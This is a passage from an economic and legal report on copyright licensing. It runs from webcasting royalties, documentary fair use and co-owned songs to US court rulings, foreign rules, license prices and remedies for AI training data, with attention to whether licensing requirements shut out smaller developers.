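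The lower rates applied only to stations below a revenue limit ($500,000 in 2003), so a growing station could face a sudden jump in cost. The lower rates were also temporary. Later versions expired at the end of 2015, and Live365, which hosted thousands of small stations, shut down within weeks. It had also lost its investors' backing, so the expiry may not have been the only cause.

### Documentary film and its insurers

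American documentary makers could legally rely on fair use, but many could not do so in practice. Broadcasters would not show a film without errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement, and insurers wanted a detailed record showing that the filmmaker had cleared everything. Jeffrey Tuchman, one of 45 documentary filmmakers interviewed for *Untold Stories* (Aufderheide and Jaszi, 2004), could not offer to take the legal risk himself, because broadcasters rejected any film whose paperwork fell short of their lawyers' standards.

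The cost of clearing rights varied widely between films. Gerardine Wurzburg estimated it at $5,000 to $10,000 out of a budget of $150,000 to $200,000, and said rights had once cost little or nothing. The producer of a 1999 film about Ella Fitzgerald estimated that rights took 60 percent of a budget of more than $1 million. Jonathan Caouette made *Tarnation*, about his own family, for $218 in cash, but it eventually cost $400,000, mostly for clearance.

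Many owners also insisted on a "most favored nation" clause, which entitles each owner to the highest price any of them gets. If a film uses ten songs at $500 each, one owner who holds out for $2,000 raises the bill from $5,000 to $20,000. Katy Chevigny nearly lost a broadcast this way. She had promised the same $500 for every song in a $150,000 film, but the owner of "Happy Birthday" wanted about $2,000. The owner gave in around the time of the first broadcast.

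Filmmakers with experience and contacts could usually work around clearance demands, and several thought they could not have made their films without those advantages. Newcomers could finish a film and then find that nobody could distribute it. Chevigny's company ran a festival for activist and student work, and could not stream about half of the films because the makers had no rights to material they had copied. Veterans changed their subjects, and Jon Else had decided to avoid archive footage where he could. He had worked on *Eyes on the Prize*, a celebrated series on the civil rights movement that went off the market when its five-year licenses expired. He estimated the cost of renewing them at $500,000.

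These accounts come from filmmakers who stayed in the business and were found through professional networks and festivals, so they don't show how many others gave up. Most of the filmmakers also couldn't name a project that clearance had stopped. They prided themselves on never starting one they couldn't clear, which makes the loss very hard to measure.

In November 2005, filmmakers' associations published a Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use, developed with Aufderheide and Jaszi. *Stories Untold*, a short video from the Center for Social Media, presents the interviews as background to the statement. The statement describes four situations in which documentary makers consider copying fair: criticizing a work, quoting popular culture to illustrate a point, capturing music or television by accident while filming something else, and using material in a historical sequence. It sets limits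 for each, such as taking no more than the point requires.

By 2007 the main American insurers were covering fair use claims, usually if a lawyer vouched for them. In a later survey of 489 documentary filmmakers, fair use had gone from rare to common.

Insurers could now check a film against a written standard instead of guessing how a judge would weigh the fair use statute's general factors. Congress had not changed the statute in the meantime, so much of the burden of clearance had evidently come from the caution of insurers and broadcasters, and from filmmakers who had learned to share it. The statement helped much less with music chosen simply to set a mood, which filmmakers still had to license.

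### When one song has several owners

To put a recorded song in a film, a producer needs a license from the record company and, in practice, from every publisher with a share of the composition. American law lets one co-owner license a song alone, but most other countries require every co-owner's consent, and films sell worldwide. The average number of publishers per song rose from about 1.5 in 1958 to 6 in 2021, because hit songs now come from teams of specialist writers with different publishers.

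In *Fractional Ownership and Copyright Licensing*, Caoui and Galasso (2025) tested whether divided ownership keeps songs out of films. They matched 23,189 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 with ownership records and with the soundtracks of the 500 top-earning films in the United States each year from 2000 to 2021. They measured how divided each song's ownership was using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of its publishers' shares.

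Among the tenth of songs with the most divided ownership, 8 percent had appeared in a film, compared with 15 percent of the three-quarters with the least divided ownership. Some of that gap arises because newer songs have more owners and have had less time to be chosen. After adjusting for year, genre and chart success, Caoui and Galasso still found that the most divided songs were 3.1 percentage points less likely to be licensed, a reduction of about 20 percent. When they compared only songs by the same performer, the gap shrank to 1.6 points and was only weakly significant, though a larger sample gave a more precise result. Songs with moderately divided ownership were not clearly less likely to be licensed.

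The penalty was larger where filmmakers had alternatives, at about 27 percent for pop and rock songs and 15 percent for other genres. Caoui and Galasso found no significant effect for pop and rock songs in films about music, which often need a specific song.

Songs with many owners may differ from other songs in more than ownership, so Caoui and Galasso also studied an ownership change that didn't alter the songs. In June 2012, a consortium led by Sony's publishing company bought EMI Music Publishing for $2.2 billion. Sony took about 30 percent of EMI but began to administer EMI's whole catalog. A filmmaker who wanted a song that Sony and EMI co-owned now had one fewer company to deal with.

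| Songs, by owner before the purchase | Change in yearly chance of being licensed, relative to songs owned by neither |
|---|---|
| Sony and EMI, ownership became much less divided | +1.7 percentage points |
| Sony and EMI, smaller change | +0.4 (not significant) |
| EMI without Sony | +0.4 (weakly significant) |
| Sony without EMI | +0.2 (not significant) |

An average song in this sample had a 2 percent chance of being licensed in a given year, so 1.7 percentage points is a large increase. The result held when Caoui and Galasso left out films that Sony produced. They found no increase for songs co-owned by Sony and Warner, whose ownership had not changed. The main weakness is that few songs had been co-owned, and the whole effect comes from those whose ownership became much less divided.

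Divided ownership of a song gives its co-owners a reason to merge, because they bear most of the loss. Using assumed license fees, Caoui and Galasso estimate that a pop song with highly divided ownership earns about $27,000 less from films. Filmmakers can usually pick another song, and would gain only 1.6 to 4 percent if every song had a single owner. Co-owners could avoid a merger by letting one of them license the song for all, but they often disagree about which one. A publisher that buys its co-owner's catalog no longer needs that agreement, and the songs become easier to license. The EMI sale happened because EMI's previous owner could not service its debt, not because of this incentive.

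Films avoided divided songs mainly when their music supervisors, the people who choose and license songs, were relatively inexperienced. A supervisor who negotiates with the same publishers regularly learns how to close a complicated deal. This favors companies that license constantly over a producer making a first film. Budget seems to matter less, since low-budget and high-budget films avoided divided songs to a similar extent.

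A merger of co-owners removes a negotiation, but it also joins catalogs that used to compete. Four music publishers held 23, 20, 14 and 13 percent of the world market in 2011, and those shares alone contribute about 1,290 points to the industry's concentration index. Counting Sony and EMI as one firm raises the figure to about 1,810, just past the line for a highly concentrated market, though this doesn't subtract the catalogs that European regulators made the buyers sell. Documentary makers had seen competition shrink in this way when Getty Images and Corbis bought up small photo archives. They told Aufderheide and Jaszi that the small archives would often give a struggling film a discount and the big ones would not. Caoui and Galasso could not observe fees, so their study cannot show whether Sony charged more after 2012.

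### What kept small producers in

Only the printers got rid of their permission rule. The other fields kept theirs, but on terms that a small producer could meet. Hip-hop producers never obtained such terms for samples. Under the two-cent license, no owner could favor one manufacturer, and firms paid per copy, so they owed nothing until they began production. The webcasters' experience suggests that a set rate also has to fit what a small firm earns. A percentage of revenue adjusts to the firm's earnings automatically, but a fee per use may not fit them.

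Agreed norms instead reduce the number of licenses a producer needs. They cost little to write and require no new law, but they help only where the law already permits some copying. They also depend on insurers, because a small producer can budget for a premium but not for a lawsuit. If insurers had rejected the filmmakers' statement, broadcasters would have kept rejecting the films.

Set rates are the hardest of these to obtain once owners are used to setting their own prices. In 1908, lawyers assured Congress that it could attach a compulsory license to the new right because composers would lose nothing they already had. Owners who can already refuse permission have far more to lose from a set rate, and so more reason to fight it.

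## Must AI developers license their training data, and what does it cost?

Authors and publishers want to be able to set a price for AI training on their work or refuse it, as owners of recordings already can when hip-hop producers want to sample them. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission as of November 5, 2026.

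### Where the copying happens

A developer copies a book several times before a model learns anything from it. The developer downloads the book or scans a paper copy, then strips out page numbers and other clutter and saves a clean version. Software splits that version into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and saves them as another copy for training. The finished model consists of parameters, but it can memorize some passages closely enough to reproduce them. Any of these copies may infringe copyright unless the owner consents or the law excuses it.

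In the United States, developers who train on copyrighted work without a license usually rely on fair use as their defense. Under the Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor includes whether the use is "transformative," meaning that it serves a new purpose. Judges decide case by case, so a developer finds out whether its copying was legal only after it has copied. Google fought in court for about a decade over its scanning of library books. The law professor Kristelia García, writing in ProMarket, calls such a fight a death sentence for a start-up.

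### Two rulings in one week

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books to train Claude. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), decided on June 23, Judge William Alsup considered each set of copies separately. He found the training itself "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, according to the summary in Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025). He also ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each scan replaced the paper copy.

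Alsup ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of more than 7 million pirated books. Anthropic had kept copies even after deciding never to train on them again. He also suggested, without deciding the case on this point, that pirating a book that is for sale infringes copyright even if the developer trains on it immediately and then deletes it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces the passage. On Alsup's view, a developer has to buy a copy of each book but does not need a license to train on it.

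Two days later, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Meta won, but only because they had offered no useful evidence that the training hurt sales of their books. Chhabria wrote that the decision did not make Meta's training lawful, and that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal. His concern is now called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce any number of new ones, which may take sales from the originals even if they copy no sentences from them. Alsup had dismissed this concern by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates too many competing authors. Chhabria thought the comparison was bad because no pupil can write at a model's speed and scale.

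The judges did agree that authors could not count missed license fees as harm to their market. Counting those fees would be circular, because a developer owes them only if its use is unfair, which is what the court has to decide.

The US Copyright Office had taken a different view of lost fees in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It thought that lost fees should weigh against the developer where copyright owners offer training licenses or are likely to. It also accepted the dilution theory. It expected some training to be fair use and some not, and thought the defense would be weakest for a commercial developer that uses pirated works to produce material that competes with them. It advised the government to let a licensing market develop before intervening. Courts don't have to follow the report. Under its reasoning, every license that a rich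 developer signs is evidence that a market exists, which weakens the fair use defense of developers that did not sign one.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's decision left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, depending mainly on how willful the infringement was. Anthropic's potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

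Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 titles, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the sum was too small. Some copyright owners opted out of the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

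The $3,000 per book settles claims over past piracy and gives Anthropic no right to use the books in future, so it is not a market price for training on a book. The amount reflects the damages Anthropic risked at trial and is about four times the $750 statutory minimum. If buying and scanning a printed book costs $20, Anthropic could have acquired all 482,000 for less than $10 million and, on Alsup's reasoning, trained on them legally.

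The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and Chhabria had already disagreed with parts of Alsup's, though Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that it "remains the law today." The Korea Times reports dozens of similar lawsuits.

### The Ross Intelligence case

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training concerned Ross Intelligence, a company that had closed more than five years earlier. Ross began in 2014 as a University of Toronto team in an IBM competition. According to LawNext's *Legal research company ROSS to shut down under pressure of Thomson* (2020), it raised $4.3 million in 2015 and $8.7 million in 2017. Lawyers could type a question in plain English, and Ross's program would return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns.

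Ross's main rival was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each to the passage it summarizes. To train its program, Ross needed thousands of legal questions matched with good and bad answers, and Westlaw's headnotes and links nearly supplied them. According to the law firm Stevens & Lee (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a license and that Ross then obtained the material through a contractor.

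The contractor, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020. At a hearing that November, the judge asked Thomson Reuters's lawyer whether the company was "just completely speculating" that Ross had used its material. The lawyer called the copying a plausible inference. The case still looked uncertain when Ross's founders announced on December 11 that they were closing the business. They wrote in ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) that the lawsuit had kept them from raising another round of funding and that they were running out of money. The service ended on January 31,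 2021, but Ross kept fighting the case because it had insurance for its legal costs.

The founders had a motive to blame their opponent, and start-ups fail to raise money for many reasons. But Ross announced its closure seven months after the suit began, long before any court had decided whether it had infringed copyright. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas revised an earlier opinion and ruled that it had, rejecting its fair use defense. Unlike Alsup and Chhabria, he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against fair use, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained.

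The Third Circuit upheld that decision on September 29, 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. The judgment concerns 2,243 headnotes whose wording closely matched Ross's questions and differed clearly from the underlying opinions. The court did not decide whether Westlaw's system of legal topics was original, because Ross had not argued the point.

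*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training, so its customers never saw them. The judges replied that both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's purpose was hardly new. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, though this would have taken longer, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying." Ross pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges regarded each headnote as a complete work. On market harm, they found that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

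The ruling is narrower than some reports made it sound. TechSpot (2026) ran a headline that training an AI on someone else's editorial work is not fair use, which leaves out that Ross was copying from a direct competitor. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative, because it only returned existing passages. The decision binds only the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, while most of the large cases against chatbot developers are in California and New York.

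Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* that copyright lawyers expect litigants in generative AI cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* almost immediately. Madigan (2026) makes the case for rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. On the other side, Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to the wording of an idea that can be expressed in very few ways. The ruling probably helps a newspaper suing over a chatbot's news summaries more than it helps a novelist, because the newspaper can more easily show that the chatbot does the same job as its articles.

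### Rules in other countries

Other governments have tried to settle the question by statute.

| | May a company train on published work without asking? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | In force |
| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | In force |
| Japan | Yes, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner | In force since 2019 |
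| India | Yes, but it must pay a royalty | Proposed in December 2025 |

Under EU law, copyright owners who opt out of AI training can refuse permission or set a price, much as American owners could without fair use. Owners who have put work online must opt out in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data.

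The British government proposed a similar opt-out rule in December 2024, then dropped it as its preferred option after musicians, writers and other creators objected. Japan's law allows commercial training if the purpose is to analyze works rather than enjoy them. Official guidance warns that this exception may not cover copying a database sold for data analysis, which matters for cases like Ross's.

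An Indian government committee has proposed a compulsory license in a working paper. Copyright owners could not refuse, developers would pay a share of their revenue once they sold a product, and a single body would collect and distribute the money. A start-up with no sales would owe nothing, which avoids the problem that small internet radio stations had with a fee per song.

A country's copyright law normally covers only copies made there, so a developer may be able to avoid a strict rule by training elsewhere. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's fallback argument that the finished model was an infringing copy.

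### What licenses cost

Many developers have bought licenses without waiting for the courts. Most keep the price secret, but a few figures have reached the press.

| Payer | Owner | Reported price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp (2024) | $250 million | Five years |
| Google | Reddit (2024) | $60 million a year | Not public |
| Microsoft | Taylor & Francis, academic publisher (2024) | Over $10 million at first, then recurring payments | To 2027 |
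| Microsoft | HarperCollins (2024) | $5,000 per book, half to the author | Three years |
| Amazon | The New York Times (2025) | $20–25 million a year | Several years |

Many recent deals have no public price. Universal Music and Warner Music, for example, settled lawsuits against the AI music companies Udio and Suno in late 2025 and licensed their catalogs, but did not say for how much.

The table is only a rough guide to the price of training data. OpenAI's deal with News Corp also lets ChatGPT display the publisher's journalism in its answers, and OpenAI reportedly pays partly in credits for its own products. Developers may also be paying partly to avoid lawsuits. Reddit licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI, although García describes deals like these as exclusive.

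A $250 million data bill, which covers only one publisher's archive, would raise costs by 25 percent for a developer with a $1 billion training budget, to $1.25 billion. For a developer with a $20 million budget, it would raise costs to $270 million, or 13.5 times the original budget. Spread over five years, the bill would be $50 million a year. That is about a quarter of a percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, but two and a half times the smaller developer's whole training budget. A small developer might negotiate a lower price, as some documentary makers did with small photo archives, but owners are not obliged to offer one.

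Besides paying for licenses, developers may have to negotiate with many separate rights holders. According to Chhabria's opinion, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses for books before it turned to pirate libraries. The company found that publishers often did not hold the right to license books for training. Individual authors held that right, and no organization could negotiate for all of them.

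In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write each model's training data from scratch. Even at very low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

A rough calculation shows why paying people to write a model's training data would cost so much more than training the model. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. People writing 2,000 words an hour would need about 5.6 billion hours to produce them. At $4 an hour, their wages would come to about $22.5 billion, or 225 times the cost of a $100 million training run.

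Kandpal and Raffel use this estimate to argue that developers should pay the people who write their data, but it is a poor forecast of license costs. The text already exists, people mostly wrote it for other reasons, and an owner who licenses it to one developer can still sell it to others. Competition among owners of similar material could therefore push the price far below the cost of writing it. But an owner whose material developers can't replace could charge far more. At $3,000 a book, the Anthropic settlement comes to 3 cents a word for a book of 100,000 words, which is 15 times the wage cost in the example. At that rate, 11 trillion words would cost more than $300 billion.

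## Would required data licenses shut out smaller developers?

Digital rights groups say that a license requirement would leave AI training to companies that already own data or can afford to buy it. Publishers and record labels reply that data is an input like any other, and that small developers could buy it in small amounts.

### The argument and the reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that developers cannot identify the owners of billions of works, let alone sign a contract with each. Carrier and Slater (2025) note in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that no official registry lists every copyrighted work and its owner. They add that copyright attaches automatically to each web page, and that people who comment on Reddit or a local newspaper's site own their comments. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and often nobody actively manages the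 rights. Start-ups usually can't pay staff to work through these problems, as a large company can.

García adds that exclusive deals could prevent newcomers from licensing the best archives at any price. Owners may also want something other than money, such as early access to advanced AI tools, which a start-up does not have.

Copyhype (2025), a copyright law blog, answered Carrier and Slater by arguing that developers pay engineers, chip makers and power companies, and that nobody proposes to make chips free so that start-ups can compete. Unlicensed data costs money too. Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to build a similar collection, and spent "tens of millions of dollars" on it. Copyhype expects that if developers had to buy licenses, sellers would offer datasets at various sizes and prices, as software companies do.

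Both sides have ties to the industries involved. Slater worked on public policy at Google from 2007 to 2022. Matthew Stratton, who makes the most detailed case that licensing is practical, was a lawyer for the Association of American Publishers.

### How many licenses, and at what price

In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025) counts the contracts a developer would need for professional writing. Fifteen news groups account for 10 to 13.5 percent of the web addresses in three text collections like those developers train on. The publishers' association has about 110 members, and a license from one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. A few dozen contracts could therefore cover a large amount of edited text.

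But about 87 to 90 percent of the addresses in those collections belong to someone else. Stratton leaves amateur writing for others to study, so the count shows that licensing is practical only if the law requires licenses for professional work alone. If it required them for every blog post and product review, even Google could not sign enough contracts. Developers would then have to train on less data or risk being sued, and large companies could withstand either more easily.

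Stratton's evidence that developers can afford licenses is mostly the market values of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. He also quotes comments to the US Copyright Office from Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he reads as admissions that big companies could afford licenses. Andreessen Horowitz said in the same sentence that start-ups would be "shut out of the development race entirely," and Anthropic said that only the best-funded organizations could take part. Stratton calls this concern for start-ups unconvincing, but doesn't estimate what a start-up would pay. He names several new companies, including Created by Humans, that aim to arrange licenses for small developers. The Copyright Clearance Center already sells businesses a collective license to use material in their internal AI systems, but it doesn't cover training a model for sale.

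License prices would depend on how easily a developer can replace one owner's material with another's. Meta told the Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable," because a large and varied collection works equally well without any particular piece. If so, owners of similar material would compete on price, and royalty stacking would be a smaller problem than it was for hip-hop producers who had already finished their songs. Meta's point is more convincing for single works than for whole categories, because a developer that can do without one newspaper probably still needs news.

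Licensing ten archives at the price OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, $50 million a year each, would cost a developer $500 million a year. That is about 1.5 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025, but it would nearly double the spending of Z.ai, which was running at about $600 million a year. In the entry model, raising every firm's fixed cost from $600 million to $1.1 billion reduces a market of nine firms to six. License fees of that size would matter even though the cost of computing already keeps most companies out. A developer building a smaller model can also rent fewer chips, but it would still pay the same flat fee for an archive.

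The evidence that exclusive deals would shut out smaller developers is weaker. Reddit licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI, and Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* counts more than 100 deals between AI companies and publishers, covering over 700 news brands. Exclusive deals remain possible, since the judge in the government's search case against Google declined to ban agreements that give Google exclusive access to publishers' content. Refusal is the greater danger where the owner sells a competing product. Westlaw, for example, refused Ross a license. Getty Images also competes with AI developers, having released an image generator trained on its own library shortly after suing Stability AI.

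Small developers who rely on fair use already have to guess how a judge will rule, which weakens the argument that required licenses would expose them to lawsuits. A clear license requirement would remove that doubt for works whose owners the developer can find, but using any other work would almost certainly make the developer liable, where now it only might. Even a duty to disclose could be expensive. California's proposed A.B. 412 would require developers of any size to identify the registered works they trained on, and EFF compares the federal copyright registration system to a card catalog that software cannot read.

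### Developers that already own data

Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, each with more than a billion users. Carrier and Slater say the companies' standard terms give them "effectively unfettered legal access" to train on what users post. SpaceX's xAI has the social network X, whose terms have expressly allowed AI training since November 2024. In June 2025, X barred outside developers from using its posts to train large models.

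Terms of service give a platform fewer rights than this suggests. Users can license only what they own, so someone who uploads a Hollywood film gives Google no right to train on it. Privacy law can add limits, and Meta lets European users object to the use of their posts. Posts also don't supply everything a developer needs. Google owns YouTube but still pays for Reddit data, and Meta downloaded pirated books despite having Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff also discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get long texts, according to reporting that Stratton cites.

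Google has also scanned 40 million books, which Carrier and Slater estimate cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but Google borrowed many of its books from libraries, so it may need permission to train on them. If courts let Google train on them without permission, a rival would have to repeat the work. At $20 a book, 40 million books would cost $800 million.

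Each side expects the other's policy to strengthen companies that own data. EFF thinks required licenses would favor companies with their own data. Copyhype quotes the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that weak copyright would have the same effect, because only companies that also sell something else could afford to produce content they cannot charge for. A license requirement would raise a newcomer's costs at once, while the effect Barnett predicts would take years to appear because it depends on how much new work people produce.

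### Can a developer avoid licenses altogether?

A developer can choose to train only on text that is in the public domain or under an open license, which lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. In June 2025, Kandpal, Raffel and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They used it to train two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

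Comma performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which had trained on similar amounts of largely unlicensed text. It was better at coding and tests of knowledge, and worse at everyday common sense, perhaps because few people put an open license on casual writing. Llama 1 and 2 dated from 2023, so openly licensed text had produced a small model roughly two years behind. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but trained on 36 trillion tokens, performed far better.

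Other projects have collected more text. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, contains about two trillion tokens of open and public-domain material in many languages. Apertus, a Swiss model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2025, but its developers reached that total by using public web pages whose owners had not opted out. That would not satisfy a rule requiring permission. Open text can support a useful specialized model, but no one has yet used it alone to train a model near the frontier.

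Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, can supplement a small collection. It made up about 40 percent of the training mix for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model that produced much of this text, on some science and math tests. García cites researchers who warn that models trained mostly on AI output degrade, but Microsoft's developers avoided this by carefully selecting the synthetic text and mixing it with human writing.

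Synthetic data can reduce a developer's need for human-written text more easily than it can eliminate it. Microsoft based much of Phi-4's synthetic text on passages from web pages, books and code, and GPT-4o, which helped generate that text, had learned from human writing. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models. A start-up can use an open-weight model instead, if that model's license allows it, but then it relies on data that someone else had to acquire. Synthetic data is most useful for math and programming, where software can check the answers, and least useful for recent news or facts that appear only in a private archive.

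### What happened to AI music

Suno and Udio sell AI systems that turn a written description into a song. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both start-ups in June 2024 for training on recordings without permission. The case against Suno originally covered 560 recordings, so damages at the legal maximum of $150,000 each would come to $84 million. A second suit against Suno covers more than 60,000 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Damages in that suit would exceed $9 billion at the maximum and $45 million at the minimum of $750 each.

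The court will not receive the main motions on fair use in the first case until June 2027, three years after the labels sued. Suno has been able to wait partly because investors kept backing it, putting in $250 million in November 2025. Ross, by contrast, could not raise another round of funding once it was in court.

Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, and its customers immediately became unable to download the songs they had made. Newsday reported that many customers were angry and vowed to cancel their subscriptions. Udio then allowed downloads for 48 hours while it changed its business to comply with the settlement, according to FBC News' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads* (2025). Udio planned a new service where people could remix songs by artists who had agreed to take part, but could not take the results elsewhere.

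Suno settled with Warner a month later and kept more of its original product. It capped monthly downloads and, according to Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026), promised to replace its models with licensed ones. The new models, called v6, arrived in September 2026. By then Suno also had deals with BMG and Believe, two smaller music companies. Suno's chief product officer said the company trained v6 from scratch without data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

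If that is right, a developer can build a commercial music model without licenses from two of the three major labels. But Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to use unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Constantin notes that Suno has not disclosed which catalogs it used or how much music they contained.

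Suno built v6 using user data and staff experience from its older models, which a new company would lack. Those models produced two versions of each song, and Suno trained v6 partly on which version users preferred. Suno therefore built its audience and expertise before it paid for licenses, and a company that buys licenses first has to raise money without either.

Some newcomers have obtained licenses. The little-known start-up Klay signed six separate agreements in November 2025 with all three major labels and their publishing companies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*. Universal, at least, has not reserved its catalog for a single developer. It has also licensed Udio, Spotify and Nvidia, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026),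 and it announced a deal with the AI audio company ElevenLabs in September 2026 (Universal Music Group, 2026).

The labels have had more influence over what developers can sell than over how many get a license. Klay describes its product as interactive listening, ElevenLabs is building a remix service for fans, and Spotify plans to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). These products depend on existing songs. An open-ended song generator competes with those songs, which gives labels a reason to refuse a license or restrict downloads. Suno has accused Universal and Sony of acting anticompetitively to extend a monopoly over music.

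Developers of general-purpose chatbots would have to find far more copyright owners than a music company does. But a single refusal would do less damage, because no three publishers control most of the world's text.

### Why a percentage is easier to pay

The partner labels receive a share of Suno's revenue, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), though the terms are secret. Comparing two licenses that cost the same in total shows how much revenue sharing would help a hypothetical start-up whose revenue grows from nothing to $500 million over five years.

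| Year | Revenue | Flat fee | 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $7.6 million | $0 |
| 2 | $10 million | $7.6 million | $0.5 million |
| 3 | $50 million | $7.6 million | $2.5 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $7.6 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $500 million | $7.6 million | $25 million |
| Total | $760 million | $38 million | $38 million |

By the end of the second year, the start-up has paid $15.2 million under the flat fee, more than its total revenue to date, compared with $0.5 million under the percentage. Most start-ups fail. If this one has a one-in-five chance of surviving past year two, its expected payments are about $19.8 million under the flat fee (15.2 + 0.2 × 22.8) and $8 million under the percentage (0.5 + 0.2 × 37.5).

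The owners would lose the difference, so they would want a higher rate. To keep their expected income at $19.8 million, they would have to charge about 12 percent. A successful start-up would then pay about $94 million over the five years instead of $38 million, but mostly after it had become a large company.

Owners who license data for a percentage of revenue often demand a minimum payment, which works like a flat fee. Percentages owed to different owners can also add up, as publishers' shares do in a song with many samples. Even a single 5 percent royalty takes half the profit of a company with a 10 percent profit margin. A percentage therefore helps newcomers most when one rate covers all the owners and has no minimum.

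### Which remedy would help a newcomer most?

Lawmakers could change who may refuse a newcomer, when it pays, or both.

| Remedy | Can an owner refuse a newcomer? | Payment before the newcomer has revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory license | No | None, if the rate is a share of revenue |
| Voluntary collective license | Yes, by not joining | Depends on the terms |
| Extended collective license | Yes, by opting out | Depends on the terms |
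| Levy on AI revenue, with a right to train | No | None |
| Research exception | No, if the project qualifies | None |
| Exemption for small firms | Not while the firm stays small | None |

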